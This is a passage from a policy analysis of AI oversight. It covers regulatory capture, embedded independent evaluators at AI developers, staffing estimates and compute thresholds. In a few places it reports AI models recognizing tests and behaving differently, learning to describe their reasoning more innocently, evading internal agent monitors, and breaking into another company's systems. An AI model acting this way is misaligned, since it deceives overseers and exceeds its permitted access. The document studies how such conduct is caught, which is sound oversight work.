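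Neither failure shows how often embedded staff prevent one, because problems that inspectors get fixed in time rarely make the news. The two failures do suggest that an AI regulator needs more than staff on site for effective oversight. Those staff also need the right expertise, sources of information other than the company, and superiors who will act on their findings.

### Capture and its remedies

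Capture is the main objection to placing overseers inside companies. People who spend years in the same building tend to adopt the same view of what is normal. An examiner may also hope for a job at the company, or may soften a criticism to keep its managers cooperative. The NRC responded to this concern as early as 1979, saying that its regional supervisors were watching for capture.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States and keeps examiners in the offices of the largest. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found gaps in the OCC's defences against regulatory capture. Examiners did not have to record important conversations with bankers, even those that might affect whether the OCC took action. Examination teams also had to delete drafts of key documents, as American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory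 capture* reported. And the OCC had no policy of checking its data on conflicts of interest when it chose a team to examine a bank.

GAO showed that it would have been hard to detect whether a bank had captured its examiners, but did not show that any bank had. If an examiner drops a criticism after meeting with the bank, and there is no record of the meeting and no earlier draft, nobody can tell later whether the bank made a good argument or the examiner gave in.

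Rotation is the most common remedy. The OCC moves the lead examiner of each large bank to a different bank every five years, according to GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019). NRC residents could stay at one plant for at most seven years, according to the agency's 2022 programme description, but the NRC does not limit someone's total time as a resident. In 2024, GAO found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many banks, did not require its case managers to rotate, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

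Regulators lose knowledge of the company when they rotate staff, and that knowledge is the main reason for having a dedicated team. If a new lead examiner needs a year to understand a bank, only four years of a five-year posting are fully useful. The loss might be smaller for an AI developer, because knowledge of the company goes out of date quickly anyway.

Cooling-off periods are meant to keep the hope of a future job from influencing examiners. For a year after leaving the agency, a senior bank examiner in the United States may not work for a bank they examined, but may join a competitor. This rule would be hard to adapt to an industry with very few companies. An examiner barred from one of five AI developers would still have reason to impress the other four. Extending the ban to all five would shut experts out of their own field for a year, which would deter many from joining the regulator.

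A third approach is to have someone else check the examiner's work. The OCC has other staff review findings before it sends final conclusions to the bank. NRC residents must spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, and managers should watch each inspector at work at least once a year. Senior NRC managers also ask plant owners what they think of the inspectors, which may catch unfair treatment but could equally reward leniency.

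These safeguards are easy to neglect when there are too few staff. The NRC missed its 2025 targets for completing standard inspections and for giving resident inspectors experience elsewhere. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) attributes both misses to the government shutdown that autumn. Seven resident offices also fell below 90% of their intended staffing during the year.

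The OCC once planned to go further and move its examiners out of the large banks' offices altogether. Joseph Otting, who became Comptroller in 2017, abandoned the plan as impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

There is little direct evidence on how well any of this works. The most useful evidence comes from American banks that state and federal examiners inspect alternately on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that federal examiners were about twice as likely as state examiners to lower the same bank's rating. Who does the examining clearly matters a great deal, which is a good reason to bring in a second examiner. But the study compares agencies, so it can't establish that rotating examiners within one agency does much good.

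### Whether fewer banks are easier to monitor

Some economists have argued that a banking system with a few large banks is easier to supervise, and therefore more stable, than one with many small banks. This is close to the argument about AI developers. Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine tested the banking argument in *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* (2006), using data on 69 countries and 47 banking crises from 1980 to 1997. They measured concentration as the share of a country's bank assets held by its three largest banks, then estimated how it related to the chance of a crisis, controlling for economic growth, inflation, regulation and other conditions.

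Countries with more concentrated banking systems had fewer crises, which fits the monitoring argument but also fits other explanations. Large banks may lend to a wider range of customers and regions, so that no single downturn ruins them, or they may earn higher profits that cushion their losses.

In *Bank Concentration and Fragility* (2005), the same three economists tried to separate these explanations. They found some support for the idea that concentrated systems are safer because their banks are larger and better diversified, but no similar support for the idea that such systems are easier to monitor.

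The cross-country evidence favours concentration in banking, but not because concentration makes monitoring easier, which is the reason that matters for AI. The evidence isn't conclusive, because ease of monitoring is hard to measure across countries, the data stop a decade before the 2008 crisis, and a system in which three banks hold most of the assets may still contain hundreds of others that need supervision. A general banking crisis also differs from one company's catastrophic failure. But diversification, the explanation that did better, has no obvious equivalent in AI safety. Having many products doesn't protect a developer from a dangerous model in the way that having many borrowers protects a bank from one bad loan.

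The 2006 study also found that crises were more likely in countries that restricted entry into banking or limited what banks could do. These results therefore don't support a rule that keeps the number of AI developers small by shutting out newcomers.

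## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

Some AI developers have recently begun letting outside experts work in their offices, as nuclear plants and large banks have long had to. An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor, usually from a private organisation rather than a government, with nearly the same access to a company's systems and staff as an employee. The few assessments so far offer the first direct evidence of how many people it takes to examine a frontier developer closely.

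### What testing from outside misses

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model through an API shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons this isn't enough. A model can cause serious trouble inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model that employees are running. And a model may detect a test and behave differently.

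As training goes on, a model can become more likely to recognize that it is being tested. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model voiced awareness of a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. A bad tendency can also grow during training and then disappear from view because the model learns to describe its reasoning more innocently. Someone who tests only the released version may find no trace of it, but an evaluator inside the company can test copies saved at earlier stages.

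Evaluators on site can also question the engineers who run a safety system, sit in on meetings and read incident reports, then check what they learn against the system itself. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) carried out the first embedded assessment, at Anthropic, and described one weakness it found as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

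### Guests with a contract

An embedded evaluator works under a contract that the company can decline to renew, whereas an NRC resident inspector has a legal right to enter the plant. In early 2026, METR reviewed the risks from AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* disclosed that any of the four companies could have dropped out partway through without an announcement.

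Nuclear plant owners must pay the NRC's fees whatever the inspectors find, but Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is taking no payment from OpenAI for a six-week assessment there that starts in early December. OpenAI covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This arrangement helps to protect Transluce's independence, but Transluce must fund salaries from other sources and would need more money for each company it added.

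OpenAI must also approve each member of the Transluce team beforehand, and it decides whether to grant any further access the team requests. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Some official inspectors face similar limits. Charnock and colleagues note that states must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends.

The biggest difference is that the NRC can order a reactor to shut down, while an evaluator has no power to stop a release. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

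That leaves publicity as an evaluator's main source of influence, and companies limit that as well. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers move faster. Bank supervisors also keep most of their evidence secret, but they can order a bank to change, while an evaluator that can't publish its evidence depends on readers trusting its conclusions.

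### The first assessments

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. The exercise, proposed by an Anthropic employee, revealed several weaknesses the company hadn't known about, but it tested only part of one safety system.

Later in the year, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tested the equivalent system at OpenAI for three weeks with deep access. They also found gaps, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published on 22 October. (Separately, the two organisations spent six days on site investigating how OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.)

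The newest projects are much bigger. Six METR employees now work at Anthropic, with access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI to look for signs that models try to undermine their own training or the company's controls.

| Assessment | People | Length | Person-weeks |
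|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026: part of the agent monitoring | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 2026: agent monitoring | 2 | 3 weeks | 6 |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026: whether models subvert control | 6 | 4 months | About 100 |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026: risk assessments | 6 | Ongoing | 6 each week |

A first search for weaknesses evidently takes little work, since three person-weeks were enough to find some at Anthropic. A regulator deciding whether a company is safe enough would want to know that no serious weaknesses remain, and establishing that takes far more work. The small pilots are therefore a poor guide to how much work full oversight would take. Apollo's project is probably a better guide, though it also covers only one kind of risk.

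### How many people continuous assessment would need

Charnock and colleagues discuss seven choices that a company and its evaluators must make. The ones that matter most for staffing are what the evaluators examine, whether they stay or return periodically, how much they publish, and where they take serious concerns.

One proposal recommends that independent evaluators cover at least three subjects: how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions and permissions those agents have, and whether its models are aligned (roughly, whether they pursue the goals their developers intended). Alignment is the most demanding of these, because evaluators would need about as much expertise as the company's senior alignment researchers to judge whether today's methods will still work on the next models.

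Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously, because a developer's systems keep changing, and to publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company would check each report before publication and could redact sensitive information. A senior employee would be responsible for responding, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government. Beyond testing, someone would have to write the reports, negotiate redactions and check whether the company has made the fixes it promised.

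The pilots allow a rough estimate of the staff needed. Monitoring might take two people, as at OpenAI, and restrictions and permissions two more, although as far as Charnock and colleagues knew, nobody had yet assessed those in this way. Alignment might take six, the size of Apollo's team, and reporting and follow-up one or two, for a total of 11 or 12 people per company. If METR's six people at Anthropic could cover all three subjects, the total would be about half that. Six to twelve seems reasonable, but the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two because nobody has yet run a continuous assessment for a full year.

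This is fewer than the 15 to 20 people the Federal Reserve assigned to each of the largest banks, but the evaluators would also cover less. For example, their three subjects don't include how well the company protects the model's weights from theft, which Charnock and colleagues would like evaluators to examine eventually. At nine people per company, the middle of the range, five developers would need 45 evaluators and fifty would need 450.

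Periodic visits would take far less staff time. If two people came for three weeks, twice a year, for each of the three subjects, they would spend 36 person-weeks a year at the company. That is less than one full-time job, or perhaps two once preparation and writing up are included. Sixty evaluators could then cover about thirty companies, compared with six or seven if they were there permanently. The number of developers that a fixed pool of experts can oversee therefore depends heavily on how often they need to be on site.

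Evaluators' knowledge goes out of date between visits. METR's October report on OpenAI described the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. If developers update their models almost weekly, as Ball reports, evaluators who return after six months will have to relearn a good deal. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic visits only as a temporary measure, with extra investigations after serious incidents.

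Developers also have to commit engineers' time to explaining systems, supervising access to sensitive equipment and answering questions. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that much of the preparation resembles what a company does for any new employee.

### From promises to a proposed law

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up. The first of its three steps is to embed independent evaluators in AI companies. They would let outsiders verify that companies were keeping their agreements, report incidents, and help assess how companies train their models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its competitors, and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

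Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised evaluators employee-like access too. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support. That commits their companies to less than Altman's promise does.

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter about what would make these promises credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

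1. Evaluators control what they write, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and talk directly to the company's board. Redactions protect only a few interests, such as security and privacy, and the company has limited time to make them.
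4. Companies don't retaliate against unwelcome findings, whether through lawsuits or by putting the evaluators' funding at risk.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They also include people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so the letter partly sets out the terms on which evaluators themselves would like to work.

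The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety agreement that six companies signed on 29 September, sounds less demanding. Its signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could arguably do this without giving anyone employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that when OpenAI announced its own programme in November, it cited the accord but did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

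Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further the same month, listing embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing the frontier as a whole. A law could give evaluators a right of entry that companies could not withdraw, but it would still have to settle who chooses and pays them. Anthropic has set a target of 15 December for a proposal on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

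### Whether companies are policing themselves

Critics say that a company that chooses its own overseers, and can dismiss them, is still policing itself. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the legal standard of independence for accountants.

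METR has acknowledged that its reliance on good relations with the companies affected its review of the four developers. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Bank examiners can also be tempted to go easy on a bank, as the record of regulatory capture suggests, but a bank can't end its own examination.

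OpenAI's programme has attracted similar criticism. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluating organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. It also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

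OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

Evaluators' published findings are a better defence of voluntary access. Both tests of agent monitoring exposed weaknesses in the host company's systems. METR's November assessment, despite its redactions, alarmed people in the field about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR reports that it led to calls for new regulation. METR also stands by its earlier conclusions, and it never claimed that its four-company pilot would provide robust accountability.

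The critics are right about voluntary evaluators' limited authority, but they underrate the information these evaluators provide. Voluntary evaluators have told the public things it could hardly have learned otherwise. Nobody knows how a company would respond if its evaluators concluded that it should hold back a valuable model. Voluntary access also leaves out companies that refuse it. Charnock and colleagues worry that it may even favour those companies, since only the ones that let evaluators in risk embarrassment.

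### Few organisations can do this work

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. METR is working with both companies, so there are six organisations in total, not counting those in early discussions, or seven with Redwood Research.

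The seven organisations aren't interchangeable. Goodfire specialises in analysing what happens inside a model, and SecureBio in biological risks. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work. Only a few of the seven have examined how a developer controls its own AI agents.

By the estimate above, even five developers would need 30 to 60 evaluators. Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand to increase the supply eventually. Until then, organisations may have to take people from research and testing models before release. Regulators will want to hire many of the same people.

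For now, however, evaluators may find it harder to get permission from AI companies than to find enough staff, and a larger team would face the same limits on its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the four-month project. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

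## How many developers there are to oversee

A shortage of evaluators matters less if there are few companies to evaluate. The monitoring argument's fourth premise, that there are few dangerous developers, is roughly true today. The count ranges from five to more than a dozen, depending on the definition of a frontier developer.

### Today's numbers

The narrowest count includes only the companies with the most computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on the industry, tracks five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. In mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American firms were at the frontier.

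California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to answer the bill's opponents, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both laws bind only the companies that develop models.

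Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. That number is plausible, but Brookings also wrote that no existing model had passed the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would mean the law covers no one. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Epoch AI has identified 33 such models from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Another 22 models might be above the threshold. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the true figures are probably higher by now.

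The EU's AI Act may not cover all 12 developers. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A model sold only in China would normally fall outside it. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the act may apply to models they never release.

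The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for these developers. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which gives no figure. If there are about a dozen relevant providers, "most" means at least seven.

Three of the developers on Epoch AI's list are Chinese: ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei. DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't on it but belong in any count based on what models can do. In July 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Software developers ranked it above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 on a blind coding leaderboard, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). European law covers these companies if they offer their models in Europe, but a regulator has little power to enforce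 it against a firm whose staff and computers are all in China.

| Definition | Number of developers |
|---|---|
| Leaders in computing power | 5 |
| Large frontier developers under SB 53 | 5 to 8 |
| Developers with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | At least 12 in mid-2025 |
| Signatories of the EU code | Most of the relevant providers, so perhaps 7 or more |
| Chinese developers at or near the frontier | At least 5 |

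Even twelve developers would need only 180 to 240 specialists if each company had a Federal Reserve-sized team, while hundreds of developers would require thousands. It is harder to say how long the number of developers will stay this low.

### Why a fixed threshold catches more models every year

Training compute is fairly easy to estimate for an ordinary language model, because training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter for each fragment of text in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters. If it trained on about 15 trillion fragments, which Caputo gives as typical for a leading model, the total is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 3.8 × 10²⁵.

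The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. The company and the regulator then know in advance whether the rules will apply, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists.

A fixed compute threshold falls further behind the frontier as training runs grow. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run in about 17 months will use ten times as much compute as today's largest, and companies well behind the leaders will be crossing a threshold set at today's level.

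According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, only two models released in 2020 used more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute, but developers released more than 40 such models in 2023. More models are now passing the EU's higher threshold too. That threshold is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

Regulators can raise a threshold, but they have been slow to do it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. In California, a state department must report every year from 2027 on whether the thresholds still make sense, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).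 An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power.

### A forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models such thresholds will cover. They began with the total computing power available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. Then they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

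The table gives median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first three rows count all models released by the end of the year, and the last row counts only that year's new ones.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP (California, New York) | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
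| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above a fixed computing threshold grows faster each year. In the historical data, models in each tenfold size range together used about ten times as much computing power as those in the range below. Each model also used about ten times as much, so every range contains about the same number of models, roughly 15 a year in the forecast. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, it moves up by 0.6 of a tenfold range annually, and about nine more new models exceed a fixed threshold each year than the year before. The medians for the EU's threshold follow a similar pattern, with 32 new models in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

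Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% ranges. This is only mildly reassuring, because they had fitted the method to the same years and some of the ranges were very wide, such as 36 to 128 for models above 10²³ FLOP in 2023.

Epoch AI's later count is a better check on the forecast of 45 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2025. By mid-2025 the count was 33, or 55 with all the uncertain models included, so the forecast seems to have been about right or a little low. For models above 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24. It projected 235 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528. Both forecasts rely on the same database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it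 seems.

The database also leaves out many models well behind the frontier. When Epoch AI made its projections, it knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP but classed only 156 as notable. As the frontier moves further above the EU's threshold, forecasts based on notable models will probably miss more and more of the models above that threshold.

The 165 models in the forecast would come from about 60 developers at the ratio on Epoch AI's list, where 12 developers had made nearly three models each. The real number is likely to be lower, because the leading companies keep releasing new models and a single company can now train several at once. With a million of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent, a developer could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and OpenAI had about 1.7 million by the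 end of 2025. But overseeing even 30 developers would take 450 to 600 specialists at the Federal Reserve's level of staffing.

### A threshold that moves with the frontier

The last row of the table barely changes from year to year. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could look up the largest existing model every three months and apply its rules to any new model at least a tenth as large. The regulator would then cover about 15 new models a year, although the range of 6 to 35 is wide enough to make staffing difficult. Epoch AI's *AI Models* database defines a frontier model as one of the ten largest at the time of its release.

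A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady by exempting models that may still be dangerous. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can help an amateur make a biological weapon. It doesn't become any safer when somebody trains a model twenty times larger, yet the rules would no longer cover new models of its size. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute size or from its distance to the frontier.

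A threshold set relative to the largest training run also has practical problems. One developer with a huge run could push all its competitors below the threshold. The regulator has to know the size of the largest run, which companies often don't disclose. Epoch AI estimates many of its figures from models' test scores, and in its own checks those estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator with the power to demand records would have more accurate figures.

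### What could bring more developers to the frontier

Compute thresholds are based on the idea that bigger training runs produce more capable models. For several years, most of the improvement came from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Only a few companies could afford the largest runs, and they had the best models.

Caputo argued in January 2025 that this period might be ending. He uses the term "pretraining frontier" for the most that pretraining alone can achieve with the available resources. The scarcest of these may be text. Leading models were using about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) out of an estimated world stock of 300 trillion. A developer that scales its model and data in proportion could therefore increase its training compute about 400-fold before running out of text. At fivefold growth a year, that would take less than four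 years. Caputo cited reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already disappointed with their latest big training runs.

If the leading developers can't extend their lead much through pretraining, others can catch up in pretraining, and competition shifts to cheaper methods. Caputo expects that many more companies would then produce frontier models. The EU's threshold would also become a worse guide to which models matter.

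One such method is to train a finished model further by rewarding it for solving problems, so it learns to reason at length before answering. OpenAI used this method for o1 in 2024. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, though Epoch AI thinks it probably used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the share of training compute spent after pretraining had risen from about 1% to 10–20%. SB 53 partly accounts for this by counting later fine-tuning towards its threshold, according to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained*. The law doesn't count the computing power a model uses while answering, although this also makes these models more capable.

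Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers and gets some of the benefit of an expensive training run without paying for it. The Stanford researchers' low-cost imitation of ChatGPT was a simple version of this. Distillation may always leave the imitator somewhat behind, but a developer can be dangerous without leading the field.

Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance also falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 each year, depending on the level. The estimate doesn't cover training costs, but cheaper models make it easier for a small company to generate training data and run experiments. Epoch AI (2026) describes Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1 as approaching the performance of American frontier models that were only months old.

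### What could keep them few

Caputo's prediction has come only partly true. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, whereas the earlier trend would have called for about 10²⁷ FLOP. But the leading companies are still buying computers. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. The company uses it for research and for serving about a billion users as well as for training, so a competitor that saves money on pretraining still has other large costs.

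In Epoch AI's median scenario, the hardware for the largest training run in 2030 costs $200 billion. Very few companies could pay that. The largest data centre Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic, already cost about $35 billion. Five companies held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

High costs don't necessarily keep the number of developers small. In Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030, 11 notable models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. If AI progress disappoints investors, only one or two developers keep spending and the number is three. If AI turns out to be hugely profitable, 56 models fall within that range even though the largest cluster costs a trillion dollars, because many more companies can raise the money. The number of developers may therefore grow fastest when the technology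 is advancing fastest, which is when it would be worst for a regulator to fall behind.

Kumar and Manning faced the same uncertainty and had to guess. If the largest run takes half of a year's training compute, at most two developers can work at that scale, and if it takes 5%, at most twenty can. The share was 46% in 2020, 15% in 2022, about 37% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, so it has not fallen steadily.

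The group of leading developers will probably stay small for the next few years, but the number of companies that can match what the leaders did a year or two earlier probably won't. The fourth premise is therefore fairly likely to hold if oversight is meant for the newest dangers, and much less likely to hold if today's models are already dangerous enough to need oversight.

### Regulating companies instead of models

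Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose a trigger based on a company's spending, so lawmakers would not have to define a dangerous model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rules would apply to all of a covered company's risky activities.

Part of their case is that training compute is getting harder to measure. Developers train models on text that other models wrote, and it isn't clear whether the computing power used to produce that text should count. It also isn't clear how to treat a run that failed halfway and restarted, or a model that keeps learning after release. Lawmakers could settle these questions, but different states might settle them differently, and companies would have a reason to stay just under the threshold. A generalist official could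 check spending more easily than compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some dangers come from the company rather than from any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory.

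A company could try to evade the rule by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that there are so few frontier firms that such a split would be easy to spot.

A spending threshold also becomes outdated, though more slowly. Epoch AI finds that spending on the largest training run has grown about threefold a year. A developer whose spending grew at that rate would go from $100 million to $1 billion in about two years. Lawmakers would still have to raise the threshold from time to time or have more companies to oversee.

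### A small company with a very capable model

A spending threshold works least well for a company that achieves a lot with little money. For example, a developer with 100 employees, $30 million in revenue and an $80 million research budget could train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then improve it so skillfully that it breaks into computer systems as well as the leading developers' models do.

| Rule | Test | Does it cover the company? |
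|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, and for most duties more than $500 million in revenue | No |
| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | No |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU |
| Moving threshold | At least a tenth of the largest known run (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | More than $1 billion a year on research and development | No |

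Only the EU's rule covers the company, and it does so partly because its threshold is out of date. With a training method four times as efficient, the company would have stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP too. The Commission could still decide that the model's abilities put it in the same class as larger ones, since compute is only one of the act's criteria, but officials would first have to notice the model.

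The example is plausible. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below SB 53's threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Kimi K3's ranking is weaker evidence, because it covers only coding and Moonshot may well be spending a great deal. Still, it shows that a company outside the usual five can match them in coding, which matters for security.

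Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would miss such a company. They suggest that if only a few firms behind the frontier had a particular dangerous capability, a separate set of rules could cover them. If the capability spread widely, governments might have to restrict who may possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure. They concede that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everything behind the frontier.

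Their proposal is still a good way to decide where a regulator's resident experts should go, since large developers will probably remain the first to reach new and poorly understood capabilities. But it needs a second way to cover unexpectedly capable models, such as the Commission's power to designate a model by its abilities. That would require a small team to test notable new models from any developer, including companies that no threshold covers. For an open-weight model like Kimi K3, the team could download the weights and begin testing.

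## The staff and powers of today's AI regulators

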